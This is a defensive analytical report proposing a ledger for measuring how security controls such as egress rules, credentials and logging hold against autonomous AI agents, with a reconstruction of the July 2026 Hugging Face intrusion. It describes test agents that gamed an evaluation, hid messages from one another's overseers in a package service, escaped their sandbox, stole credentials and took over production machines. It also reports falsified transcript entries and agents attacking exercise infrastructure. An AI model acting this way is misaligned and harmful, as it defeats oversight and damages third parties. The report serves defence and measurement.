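# Measuring which ordinary security controls stop intrusions by autonomous AI agents

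## Agent intrusions and the controls meant to stop them

An agent intrusion is unauthorised access to computer systems by an AI agent, a program built around an AI model that chooses its own steps towards a goal. Sometimes an attacker directs the agent, and sometimes the agent goes beyond a legitimate task its owner gave it. Security controls are technical and organisational measures meant to prevent, detect or limit intrusions. Most of the controls that agents encounter today, such as passwords, permissions, firewalls and logs, are older than AI agents, and security teams chose them with human attackers in mind. Defenders therefore have to find out how well these controls work against agents.

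Suppose an agent can already run commands on a server that converts files uploaded by customers. Security practitioners call this access a foothold. The agent's objective is the customer database, which is on a different machine. The defender has four controls: a firewall rule, a database credential that allows reading records but not changing them, a list of the outside addresses the server may contact, and a monitoring system that alerts the staff on call. The defender wants to know which of these will stop the agent, which will only delay it, and which will at least report it. The answer depends partly on the agent's objective. The read-only credential would prevent an agent from deleting records but not from copying them.

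### Two kinds of agent intrusion

In the first kind of intrusion, someone outside an organisation uses an agent to attack it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an early case, in which attackers used the company's Claude model to carry out the campaign. Anthropic estimated that the AI did roughly 80 to 90 percent of the work and, at its peak, made thousands of requests, often several a second (Fortune, 2025).

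Until recently, at least, attackers did not usually use AI this way. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Only 54 had used a model for lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Far more wanted help writing malicious code beforehand. But the share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of that year to 56 percent in the second, and the misuse has continued. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted up to August 2026. According to CyberScoop, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

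The second kind starts inside an organisation, when an agent that it has deployed or is testing uses the accounts and tools it was given to do something nobody authorised. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a minor case, in which an AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this. Bhushan's *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (2026) describes a more serious case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, including an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. The agents never broke out of their isolated environment. Bhushan,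 who designs authorisation systems, calls this an authority failure, because the agent could do more than anyone meant it to do. In a containment failure, by contrast, the agent defeats the controls around it.

The same event can be of both kinds, depending on whether it is viewed from the side of the victim or of the agents' operator. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an autonomous agent system breaking into the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had gone out of bounds during testing.

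The distinction matters to a defender because the two kinds meet different controls first. An outsider's agent has to get in, so it first meets authentication and up-to-date software. A deployed agent has already logged in with credentials its owner issued, so stronger authentication will not stop it from misusing them. It might be stopped by limits on what those credentials allow, a boundary around where its code runs, or a required human approval. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to pay for a renewal so that the invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may both be within the rules, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a new contract.

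Attackers can also hijack someone else's deployed agent, for instance by planting instructions in an email it will read (prompt injection). The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access, and the logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted account. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy. Although the attacker is an outsider, the relevant controls in these cases are those on the deployed agent.

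### The ordinary controls

Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the permissions its task needs. The Australian guidance describes a calendar bot that breaks this rule because it can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who is asking.

The same principle can apply to credentials, the keys and tokens with which software identifies itself. A read-only credential lets its holder view data but not change it, so a reporting agent can add up last month's sales but cannot edit an order. A short-lived credential expires, perhaps after an hour, so a stolen copy soon stops working. However, read-only access protects the accuracy of data much better than its secrecy, because nobody can reliably undo a disclosure. OpenAI also warns that a read-only connection may gain a write function in the next update. Stopping an agent does not necessarily cancel a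 token that another service already holds, so responders have to revoke credentials separately.

Strong authentication requires more proof of identity than a password. *Enterprise Mitigations*, a list of defences maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, defines multi-factor authentication as requiring two or more pieces of evidence, such as a password and a code from a physical token. An agent that finds an employee's password in an old file therefore cannot log in as that employee with the password alone. The equivalent for software is a cryptographic key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own key, and want systems to refuse any agent or key missing from a trusted register.

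Network segmentation divides a network so that a machine in one part can reach other parts only by approved routes. For example, a file-converting server can reach the storage it writes to but not payroll. Egress control limits which outside destinations a machine can contact, so that a server that builds software can fetch packages from one approved repository and connect to nothing else. This control can be looser than it appears. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a July 2026 diary entry for defenders, describes how the security company Check Point found that ChatGPT's code-running environment blocked ordinary web traffic but let another kind of traffic out. OpenAI fixed the gap in February 2026, and there was no evidence that anyone had abused it.

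Isolated execution, or sandboxing, confines running code to a closed environment. For example, a coding agent can run a destructive test in a disposable container without harming the laptop that hosts it. An agent's harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. According to OpenAI, isolation comes from the environment in which the harness runs, and the harness does not provide it automatically.

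Logging records what happened, and alerting notifies someone about it, for instance when an account that normally opens fifty customer records a day opens fifty thousand. Logs are of little use if the intruder can edit them. In one scenario from the Australian guidance, an update agent has write access to an entire file system. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The guidance therefore recommends isolating agents in environments where they cannot write to logs.

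### Preventing, detecting and limiting damage

Multi-factor authentication is meant to prevent intrusions and alerts are meant to detect them, but many controls serve more than one purpose. The segment boundary around the file-converting server prevents access to payroll and also limits the damage if the server itself is compromised. OpenAI's guide uses the term "effective blast radius" for the harm that remains possible after all the controls have been applied, and it distinguishes an attempted action from a completed effect. If a coding agent proposes an unsafe change and repository rules block it, the attempt is still worth recording even though production is unharmed.

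Prevention, limitation and detection need to be measured separately because each requires different evidence. The evidence for prevention is a refused action, and the evidence for limitation is a list of what the agent could still reach. Measuring detection requires recording both when the alert fired and when somebody acted on it. The response time is critical because agents act quickly. An agent making two requests a second makes 4,800 in the forty minutes that a person might take to read an alert and respond, so even an accurate alert can come too late to prevent any damage.

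### The vocabulary of testing

Defenders describe attacks using ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of what attackers do. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains a tactic as the "why" of an action and a technique as the "how". For example, an attacker who wants credentials (the tactic) may dump them from a machine's memory (a technique). MITRE defines a mitigation as a security concept or class of technology that can prevent a technique from succeeding, and most of the controls above are listed as mitigations. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 44 mitigations for company networks, and it adds AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. MITRE draws mainly on public incident reports, so a new method usually has to be seen before MITRE adds it.

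In a purple-team exercise, attackers and defenders work together, checking after each attack step what the controls blocked and what the defenders saw. The name combines red, for the attacking team, and blue, for the defending team. In a conventional red-team test, the attackers don't tell the defenders what they are doing, and the defenders may learn only at the end that they missed something.

A cyber range is an isolated copy of a network where a team can run attacks safely. A tester can change one control and run the same attack again, which would be reckless on a live system. But the copy may lack the real network's forgotten accounts and old exceptions.

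Layered defence, also called defence in depth, means using several controls so that an attack must defeat more than one of them. The benefit depends on the layers failing separately. If a single stolen administrator password opens the database, the firewall settings and the log server, three layers give little more protection than one.

### Why an installed control may not work

The *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) from NIST, the US standards institute, includes an assessment step to determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. An auditor who checks only whether a company has network segmentation can miss a failure on any of these tests. Suppose the company has a rule meant to keep its file-converting server from reaching payroll. Someone may have written the rule for the wrong range of addresses. An engineer may have added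 an exception for a weekend's maintenance and forgotten to remove it. Or the rule may block every direct connection as intended, while both machines can reach the same backup server and payroll data is accessible from there.

Permissions become outdated in a similar way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe systems that check an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and keep relying on the result after circumstances have changed. Networks change too. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident notes that security gaps often come from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. It recommends that organisations keep attacking their own environments with AI agents to check that the important boundaries still hold. OpenAI sells such agents, but the case for repeated testing does not depend on who does it, because a test result describes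 the network only on the day of the test.

A lack of refusals is also hard to interpret. A firewall rule that has refused nothing all year may have deterred everyone, or no intruder may have come near it. To tell these apart, someone has to send an action that the control should refuse and see what happens. OpenAI's guide calls for this kind of test, saying that validation should show the control working at the boundary, with a record of what was attempted and what occurred.

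### What changes when the attacker is an agent

Agent intrusions mostly use familiar techniques. The SANS Internet Storm Center entry makes this point about the Hugging Face intrusion, which involved exposed credentials and unpatched flaws. It recommends least privilege, short-lived credentials, and monitoring of machine accounts, all of which are long-established controls. Guru and colleagues found something similar in their data. The attacker they rated most dangerous, the one behind the 2025 espionage campaign, used 30 ATT&CK techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. That attacker differed in using an agent that chained the techniques together without waiting for a person.

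The biggest change is the number of attempts. Most of the 17,600 actions that the agents took against Hugging Face failed, according to the company's account as reported by Fortune (2026), but together they opened a path. If a filter lets through one attempt in a thousand and each attempt is independent, a person who gives up after 20 tries has about a 2 percent chance of getting past it, while an agent that makes 1,000 tries has about a 63 percent chance.

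That calculation does not fit every control. A correctly written firewall rule refuses a forbidden connection every time. An agent gains nothing by repeating itself against a control like that, but it can try every other machine, credential and route until it finds one that somebody misconfigured. A detour is another route to the same objective, taken after a refusal. Because of detours, an attack can succeed even when a control refuses every action that reaches it.

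Agents can also work in parallel and share what they find. OpenAI reports that its agents built on one another's discoveries, combining weaknesses that might have looked harmless if assessed one at a time. If one agent finds a credential by luck, all of them can use it. Agents also lose little time when an attempt fails. A human intruder may lose an evening and decide to try a target that looks easier, while an agent loses seconds of computing and continues. Controls that work mainly by making an attack tedious are therefore likely to lose more of their value against agents than controls that make an action impossible, though this prediction needs testing.

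An agent's failed actions can help defenders, since refused actions can leave traces and a noisy intruder should be easier to notice. But Hugging Face also noted that agents increase the volume of evidence defenders must interpret, so longer logs help only if the team can read them in time.

Testing also gets harder because, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, an agent may act differently on identical prompts and may change its behaviour when it is being evaluated. A control that stopped an agent in one run may have done so because the agent never tried the route that would have worked.

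## Recording what each control did

A control ledger is a table with one row for each encounter, meaning each time an agent's action meets a control that could refuse, delay or report it. A test team can fill it in during a test, and an investigator can reconstruct it from logs after a real intrusion. Accounts of attacks usually focus on how they ended, but a ledger also records the attempts along the way, so a reader can tell whether a control refused the agent or the agent never tried it.

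### Before the first row

The first step is to list every control the agent might meet and write down what each one should block or report. Unless this is done in advance, people will argue afterwards about whether a firewall rule failed or did not cover the case. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of how to contain agents with hacking skills, recommends that testers also list the credentials and outbound routes available to the agent, and try those routes before the run. After a real intrusion, the investigator needs the same list for the day it happened, and usually has to recover old configurations to build it.

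The written statements can follow the model of SP 800-53A, NIST's procedures for assessing controls, now in Revision 5 (NIST, 2022). It divides each control into separate claims called determination statements. In the previous edition, one statement about backups is that the organisation has set a backup frequency, and another is that it makes backups that often. An assessor using the current edition judges each statement "satisfied" or "other than satisfied", according to The Art of Service's *Assessment Objectives and Determination Statements*. For an egress rule, one statement might be that the list contains only approved destinations, and another that a connection to any other destination fails. Checking the second statement requires a test, which NIST defines as exercising a mechanism under specified conditions to compare its actual behaviour with what the assessor expected.

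### The fields

The example column below describes one encounter from a test on the file-converting server, in which the agent's goal is to get customer records out of the company.

| Field | What the recorder enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When the control acted, on a clock that all the logs share | 10:25:07 |
| Agent run | The run, and the agent within it | Run 14, agent 1 |
| Objective | What the agent was trying to achieve | Send customer records to an outside machine |
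| Identity used | The account, key or token behind the action | File converter's service account |
| Action | What the agent did, in general terms | Outbound transfer |
| ATT&CK technique | The catalogue's name for the method | Exfiltration Over Web Service |
| Control met | The specific control, not its type | Egress rule on the converter |
| Configuration | The control's settings at that moment | Rule version 31, six approved destinations |
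| Outcome | One of the eight categories below | Bypassed |
| Next action | What the agent did afterwards | Turned to altering the records |
| Evidence source | The log or logs that support the row | Firewall log, receiving server's log |

Some of these fields are easy to lose. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had to reconstruct when the agents that attacked Hugging Face took each action, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. Without reliable times, nobody can calculate how long a control held. The configuration field matters because people change settings during an incident, and a rule that blocked the agent at noon may not have existed at ten. In a real intrusion, the recorder often has to guess the objective and should mark it as a guess.

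The technique field lets a defender check whether a control worked as expected. For example, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-6* lists access token manipulation and account creation among the ATT&CK techniques that least privilege should protect against, and the defender can check in the ledger whether it did so on a particular day.

An agent's next action after being blocked shows whether it is trying another route, which may lead outside the area under test. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which blocked attacking agents began to attack the infrastructure running the exercise. A record covering only the target network would have included the block but missed the attacks on that infrastructure.

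OpenAI's guide has a similar minimum list for monitoring deployed agents: who started the task, which agent acted, the action and its destination, any approval or enforcement decision, and the material effect. Siddik adds the useful habit of tagging each factual claim in an incident report as preliminary until someone independent corroborates it. The tag describes the state of the evidence and does not imply the claim is unlikely. A ledger's evidence column can carry the same tag.

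### The outcomes

Each outcome describes what one control did, so an action that meets two controls gets two rows with the same action number. A product that both blocks and reports actions gets a row for each function.

| Outcome | Definition |
|---|---|
| Never reached | The control was in place, but the agent took no action in that run that it could have refused, delayed or reported. |
| Absent | The agent took an action that a listed control should cover, and no such control was running there. |
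| Misconfigured | The control was running, but its settings or operation departed from the written policy, so the action went through or no report came. |
| Bypassed | The control worked as the policy describes, and the agent still achieved what the control exists to prevent, or escaped the report it exists to make. |
| Delayed | The control held the action up for a measurable time and then let it through. |
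| Denied | The control refused the action, and the action had no effect on its target. |
| Detected without response | The control reported the action, but no response took effect before the run ended or the agent reached its objective. |
| Contained | After a report, a person or an automatic system ended both the agent's running work and its access before it reached its objective. |

The ledger should include rows for controls marked "never reached" or "absent", but the block rate should exclude them because the agent never encountered those controls.

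Whether a control was misconfigured or bypassed depends on the written policy, not on the agent's skill. An egress rule was misconfigured if data left through an exception that an engineer forgot to remove. If the data left through a service on the approved list, the agent bypassed the rule, and the policy needs to change.

An alert counts as a report only if it reaches a person or system able to act on it. *PocketAgents* (2026), which tests a library of AI defence agents, includes three trials in which the defending model wrote an analysis of the web servers it investigated but never produced the structured report that the software required. The attacker achieved a full compromise in all three. Under the definitions above, the control is classed as misconfigured rather than "detected without response" because it never issued the report.

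Most of the actions against Hugging Face failed, but a failed action counts as "denied" only when the evidence identifies the control that refused it. Actions can fail for other reasons, such as when an agent mistypes a command or looks for a file that does not exist. A control also gets no credit for damage that the agent chose not to do. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying that every destructive cloud command the agent issued carried a setting that made the system simulate the action without performing it.

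*Measurement Guide for Information Security* (NIST SP 800-55; Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024) calls for security measurements that come out the same whoever takes them. A simple check is to have two people classify the same sample of rows without conferring. If they disagree, they should tighten the definition and classify the sample again. A disagreement between "bypassed" and "misconfigured" usually means that the written policy was vague.

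### Why "never reached" is not a success

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) shows how easily a test team can make this mistake. The researchers were testing automated defenders against a program that played the attacker. The attacker was doing nothing, but they assumed that the defenders were blocking it. They found out only when they tested a defender that took no action, and it also did very well. From then on, they began each day with a calibration round in which the attacker ran with no defender present.

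Counting every run without a breach as a success can greatly overstate how well a control works. Suppose a database permission is in place for ten runs. In eight of them the agent never tries to access the database. In the other two it tries, and the permission stops it once. Nine of the ten runs have no breach, which gives a success rate of 90 percent. But the permission stopped the agent in only one of the two runs that tested it, and the other eight provide no information about whether it works.

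Calibration runs show whether the attacker can do anything, but not whether it will reach a particular control. A tester who wants evidence about the database permission may have to start the agent closer to the database or give it an objective that requires a write.

### Logs the agent cannot write to

The evidence for a row should come from a log the agent cannot edit, since an intruder may edit any log it can write to. The agent's own transcript does not qualify, because Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. A firewall should send each decision straight to a separate machine that accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones. The agent should not be able to obtain that machine's credentials from the systems under attack. Before the run, a tester can log in as the agent, try to alter an entry and confirm that the attempt fails.

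Even an accurate log can have gaps. In the cyber range experiment, blocking a machine also stopped its monitoring program from sending alerts, so the defender could no longer see what was happening there. If the program normally sends a regular signal, the recorder can notice when the signal stops and enter those hours as unobserved, instead of mistaking them for hours when nothing happened.

Wijk and colleagues estimated the completeness of their data with a method that works for any ledger. They took 100 random messages from a board that the agents had used to coordinate, and searched their transcripts for the action behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts lacked a small part of what the agent had done, so they estimated that they could see a little over 90 percent of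 the activity. Whoever keeps a ledger of controls can do the same by drawing random refusals from the firewall log and checking that each has a row in the ledger.

According to OpenAI, access gateway logs show what the agent attempted, machine logs show what state the machine was in, and harness logs often help explain the agent's purpose. The gateway and machine logs should determine the outcome. Keeping the raw logs lets others recalculate the results. *PocketAgents*, for example, provides a script that recomputes outcomes, containment rates and blocking times from saved traces.

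### Rates and times

The ledger's main measures are simple to calculate once the outcomes are consistent.

- Block rate = denied ÷ (denied + delayed + bypassed + misconfigured)
- Stop rate = attack attempts that did not reach the objective ÷ all attack attempts
- Delay = time when a detour succeeds − time of the control's first refusal
- Time to detection = time of the first report to a responder − time of the first unauthorised action
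- Time to containment = time when the agent has lost its access − time of the first unauthorised action

The block rate measures one control, and the stop rate measures the whole set of controls in place during the attempts. The block rate should be reported with the number of times the control was absent, because a firewall that covers half the machines can block every attempt on that half. The stop rate needs a time limit, such as "within 24 hours", because an agent that has failed so far may succeed later.

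Delay can matter a great deal even when the stop rate does not change. In one scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, a defending AI agent increased the attacker's time to compromise from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes, largely by replacing credentials before the attacker could use them. A stop rate would not include this delay of nearly eight hours. The number of compromised machines also fell from 11 to 6. A weaker defending model did not measurably delay the attacker, so the result is evidence about credential replacement by a particular defender, not about the control alone.

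Anyone quoting a detection time should say when the clock started. Schroeder and colleagues define mean time to detect as the average time a problem exists before someone finds it, so the clock has to start with the intrusion. Many systems start it later. The response times in *PocketAgents*, for instance, begin after a separate system has raised a trigger, so they exclude the time the attack had already been running. The average also has to account for undetected intrusions. If a team detects three intrusions out of ten, each within five minutes, reporting a mean time to detect of five minutes or less would leave out the seven it missed.

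### Runs that end before a detour succeeds

Tests have limited time and money, so a run can end before the agent completes a detour around a control. Suppose a control blocks the agent in five runs, and each run is timed from the first block. The agent completes a detour in three of them, after 1, 3 and 6 hours. The fourth run crashes after 4 hours, and the fifth reaches the test's 8-hour limit, both without a detour. Statisticians call the last two observations censored, because the control held for at least 4 hours and at least 8 hours, but how much longer it would have held is unknown.

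Dropping the censored runs gives an average delay of 3.3 hours and makes the agent appear to get through every time. Counting them as permanent successes for the control gives a stop rate of 40 percent, although one of the two runs lasted only half the test. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026), which applies reliability methods to AI agents, warns against discarding such observations because the time a system has survived is informative.

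A Kaplan-Meier survival curve uses that information. Here the curve, S(t), estimates the share of runs in which the control is still holding at time t. It starts at 1, and at each time when a detour succeeds, the analyst multiplies it by

1 − d/n

where d is the number of detours at that time and n is the number of runs still under observation, without a detour, just beforehand. At 1 hour there are five such runs and one detour, so the curve falls to 4/5, or 0.80. At 3 hours there are four runs and one detour, and 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60. The crash at 4 hours removes a run from n but does not lower the curve. At 6 hours one of the two remaining runs ends in a detour, and 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30. The estimate is therefore that the control would hold for the full 8 hours in 30 percent of runs, though five runs are far too few to rely on. The area under the curve up to 8 hours, known as the restricted mean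 survival time, is 5 hours, which is the estimated average delay within the test's limit.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied this method to AI agents that could either claim a reward, which ended the episode, or keep waiting for up to 20 steps. The study treated agents still waiting at step 20 as censored and compared models by their survival curves. It measured time in steps, not hours. Recording both is useful for intrusions, because faster computers reduce the hours an intrusion takes without changing the number of steps, and the hours determine how long a human responder has to act.

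The curve is trustworthy only if runs were stopped for reasons unrelated to how close the agent was to success. A tester who stops runs when the agent looks stuck will make the control look weaker than it is, because the remaining runs are the ones in which the agent was doing well.

Containment should be treated as a different ending, not as a run that merely went unobserved, because an agent that responders have cut off can no longer find a detour. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes the Aalen-Johansen estimator for agent runs with several possible endings. It estimates the probability that a run has ended in each possible way by a given time. According to the paper, the obstacle to doing this is missing data rather than the statistics, since evaluations seldom record the outcome of each attempt. A ledger would supply those outcomes.

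### A worked example

In run 14, the agent on the file-converting server takes 1,000 actions. Its two objectives are to send the customer records to an outside machine and to alter them. Fifty actions encounter the egress rule, 20 are attempts to write to the database with a read-only credential, and the remaining 930 encounter neither control.

The egress rule blocks the agent's first outbound attempt at 10:00 and the next 48. At 10:25 the fiftieth attempt sends the records out indirectly, through a permitted destination. The rule's block rate is 49/50, or 98 percent. It delayed the agent by 25 minutes but did not stop it from reaching the first objective.

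The read-only credential blocks the agent's first write at 10:40 and goes on to block all 20 attempts, a block rate of 100 percent. At 13:40 the agent finds a second credential, which allows writing, and alters the records. The read-only credential worked as intended and delayed the agent by three hours. The loss is attributed to whichever control should have kept the second credential out of the agent's reach, and that control gets its own row, marked as absent, misconfigured or bypassed.

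Together, the two controls blocked 69 of 70 forbidden actions, but the agent still reached both objectives. A vendor could truthfully report a block rate of almost 99 percent, and that figure would not show that the agent had succeeded.

How useful the delays were depends on the alerts. Suppose the monitoring system reported the refused writes at 10:45, and the staff on call need forty minutes to read an alert and respond. The credential's three-hour delay gave them ample time to protect the records from alteration. If nobody acted, the monitoring row reads "detected without response", and the delay made no difference. The egress rule's 25-minute delay would have been too short even if staff had responded to the first refusal.

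The delays are estimates. The agent might have come across the second credential at 13:40 even if nothing had refused its writes, or the refusals might have prompted it to search and find the credential sooner. A single run is not enough to tell which happened.

### What to count

The egress rule's 98 percent block rate depends partly on how many times the agent tried. If the agent had failed only 9 times before finding the same route, the block rate would have been 90 percent, with the same rule and the same loss. Agents that retry mechanically therefore make controls look better. Schroeder and colleagues describe a similar problem with phishing tests, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails. They say a badly designed email can produce a better success rate but less information.

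One remedy is to group repeated attempts into clusters. Attempts can be put in the same cluster if they use the same identity and technique against the same control and target, with no substantial change of approach. If the 49 refusals came from four approaches, the egress rule refused four clusters out of five, or 80 percent. The recorder should keep the individual rows and add a cluster number, so that others can group the attempts differently.

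A run is the natural unit for the stop rate, unless agents share their discoveries, in which case their runs are not independent. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. These agents made up one campaign, which for most purposes is a single observation, so it would be a serious mistake to treat them as 700 independent tests of the company's controls. Actions are useful for estimating how much work a control creates for the people who read its logs, but a claim that a control stops agents should rest on runs or campaigns.

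### When two controls act together

If a firewall refuses a connection to the database, that action doesn't test the database's own permissions. The firewall is marked "denied", and the permissions are marked "never reached" if no other action in the run tests them. Only the firewall gets credit for stopping the connection, but this doesn't show that the permissions are unnecessary, because they might have refused the same action if the firewall had let it through.

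Sometimes two controls produce a result that neither could produce alone. For example, a limit on login attempts slows the agent down, and an alert prompts a responder to revoke its access an hour later. The responder would not have acted without the alert, and would have acted too late if the limit had not slowed the agent. The ledger should record the limit as "delayed" and the alert as "contained", in separate rows with a shared action number. The analyst should report the containment as a joint result, because crediting each control separately would count one success twice. To find out what each control contributes, testers have to repeat the attack with one of them switched off.

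Controls can also interfere with each other, as in the cyber range where a block silenced the alerts. The recorder should enter that block as a change to the monitoring system's configuration at that moment. Otherwise the ledger will show that the monitoring system missed everything the agent did afterwards, without showing why.

### How the ledger fits NIST's guidance

Schroeder and colleagues recommend a standard sheet for each measure, giving its formula, target, scope, data source and the people responsible. An organisation calculates the measures from the data in the ledger. The researchers also divide measures into four types. Implementation measures show whether a control is in place, and can draw on the ledger's "absent" rows. The block rate and stop rate are effectiveness measures. The detection and containment times are efficiency measures, which here concern timeliness. Impact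 measures, such as the cost of an incident, need information from outside the ledger.

SP 800-53A is closer to the ledger, since its tests compare expected with actual behaviour one control at a time. The 2021 draft of its current edition, NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*, came with a warning that assessments are not about checklists or simple pass/fail results. That warning matters especially for agents. An assessor could fairly judge the egress rule in run 14 "satisfied" on both of its statements, because the list contained only approved destinations, and connections to all others failed. Only the ledger's outcome and next-action columns would show that the records left anyway.

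Schroeder and colleagues recommend that, where possible, the person who collects the data should not be the person who owns it, and this applies here unchanged. The team that chose and configured a firewall has an interest in whether a row is marked "misconfigured" or "bypassed", so someone else should make that decision.

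## What held and what failed in the Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a good case for trying the ledger because both companies involved have published detailed accounts. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on 27 July, gives a timeline from the victim's side. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, covers the test environment the agents came from. Neither company set out to fill in a ledger, so a reader has to piece together some rows from both accounts, and a few outcomes remain uncertain.

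### From a test to production systems

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an 898-task test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. A research model that the company never meant to release led the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Each agent worked in an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet, but it could fetch software packages from a shared service on OpenAI's network.

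The tasks include 198 that no OpenAI model has solved, some of which may be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in the package service, and from 8 July they used a previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset. The next day agents uploaded datasets that exploited flaws in Hugging Face's processing software, and they ran commands on its production machines and collected more credentials there. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off access.

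### What the totals can and cannot measure

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, covers 17,613 recovered actions, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the units that process uploaded datasets. They went from one worker to administrative access on several server clusters (groups of machines managed as one system) in less than 13 hours.

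The total of 17,613 actions is a poor denominator for a block rate because many of them could not have met a Hugging Face control. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day, with 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July and 7,677 on 11 July alone. Anzenna's *the agent was cheating on a test* notes that the actions of the first two days came before the agents touched Hugging Face's systems, which leaves 12,699 later actions. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), another security company's analysis, attributes only 271 actions to the phases that reached the internal network.

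Calculating a control's block rate requires the number of attempts on the resources it protects, which none of these totals provides. Hugging Face's access rules, for example, denied 84 operations against its credential store and cluster keys, but the published accounts do not include the number of attempts on them. Dividing 84 by 17,613 instead gives about 0.5 percent, which would make the rules look useless.

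### The controls, row by row

The table below uses the outcomes defined for the ledger. Delinea, Anzenna and Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) all rely on Hugging Face's timeline, so a row that cites any or all of them still depends on Hugging Face's own account. Some controls failed because of software flaws that nobody knew about. The ledger classes these controls as misconfigured because they didn't operate as the policy specified, even though nobody had chosen a wrong setting.

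| Control | What happened | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's block on direct internet access | It refused an agent on 9 July, and the agent got out through the package service | Denied, then a detour | OpenAI |
| Limits on what the package service could contact | Agents reached outside addresses through an unknown flaw | Misconfigured (unknown flaw) | OpenAI |
| Separate package credentials for each agent | Many workloads shared one credential, which agents used to exchange messages and later to gain administrator rights | Absent | OpenAI |
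| Repairs to the package service, 5 and 6 July | Outside requests failed on 6 July and succeeded on 8 July | Denied, then a detour | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face's list of addresses its dataset loader could contact | It refused every outside address, and agents switched to a route the list did not cover | Denied, then a detour | Delinea, Anzenna |
| Barrier between workers and the service that issues machine credentials | Agents on a worker could obtain the credentials of the underlying machine | Absent | OpenAI, Delinea |
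| Limits on those credentials within the server cluster | They refused wider listings and stored secrets | Denied | OpenAI |
| Limits on those credentials in the cloud account | They refused every attempted change | Denied | Delinea, Anzenna |
| Rule against containers that control their host machine | Agents created such containers and took over 11 machines | Absent | OpenAI, Delinea, Intelliway |
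| Least privilege for the credential connecting the server clusters | One shared credential carried full administrator rights | Misconfigured | OpenAI, Delinea |
| Short-lived credentials for an internal database | Agents logged in with a password that never expired | Absent | Delinea |
| Network limits on the main production database | Two connection attempts timed out | Denied, on thin evidence | Delinea, Anzenna |
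| VPN in front of internal systems | It accepted outside machines that presented a stolen key | Bypassed or misconfigured | OpenAI, Delinea |
| Limits on what the build system could execute | They blocked a malicious build script | Denied | Delinea, Intelliway |
| Review before a code change is merged | Nobody merged the agents' draft change | Never reached, as far as is known | OpenAI |

Seven rows contain the word "denied", and in three of them the agents got what they wanted another way. The block on direct internet access worked on 9 July, but it protected nothing because the package service offered another way out. Similarly, Anzenna says Hugging Face's address list delayed the agents by only one move.

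The limits on machine credentials are harder to judge. They worked for the identity they covered but did not protect the stored secrets. A GPT-5.6 agent that logged in as one of Hugging Face's machines could read only that machine's own entries, and OpenAI reports that its requests for wider listings and stored secrets failed. Other agents read stored secrets by using identities with more rights. Delinea describes one stored object that held 136 keys, including those for the VPN and the other server clusters. OpenAI does not say when the refusals happened, so nobody can calculate how much delay they caused.

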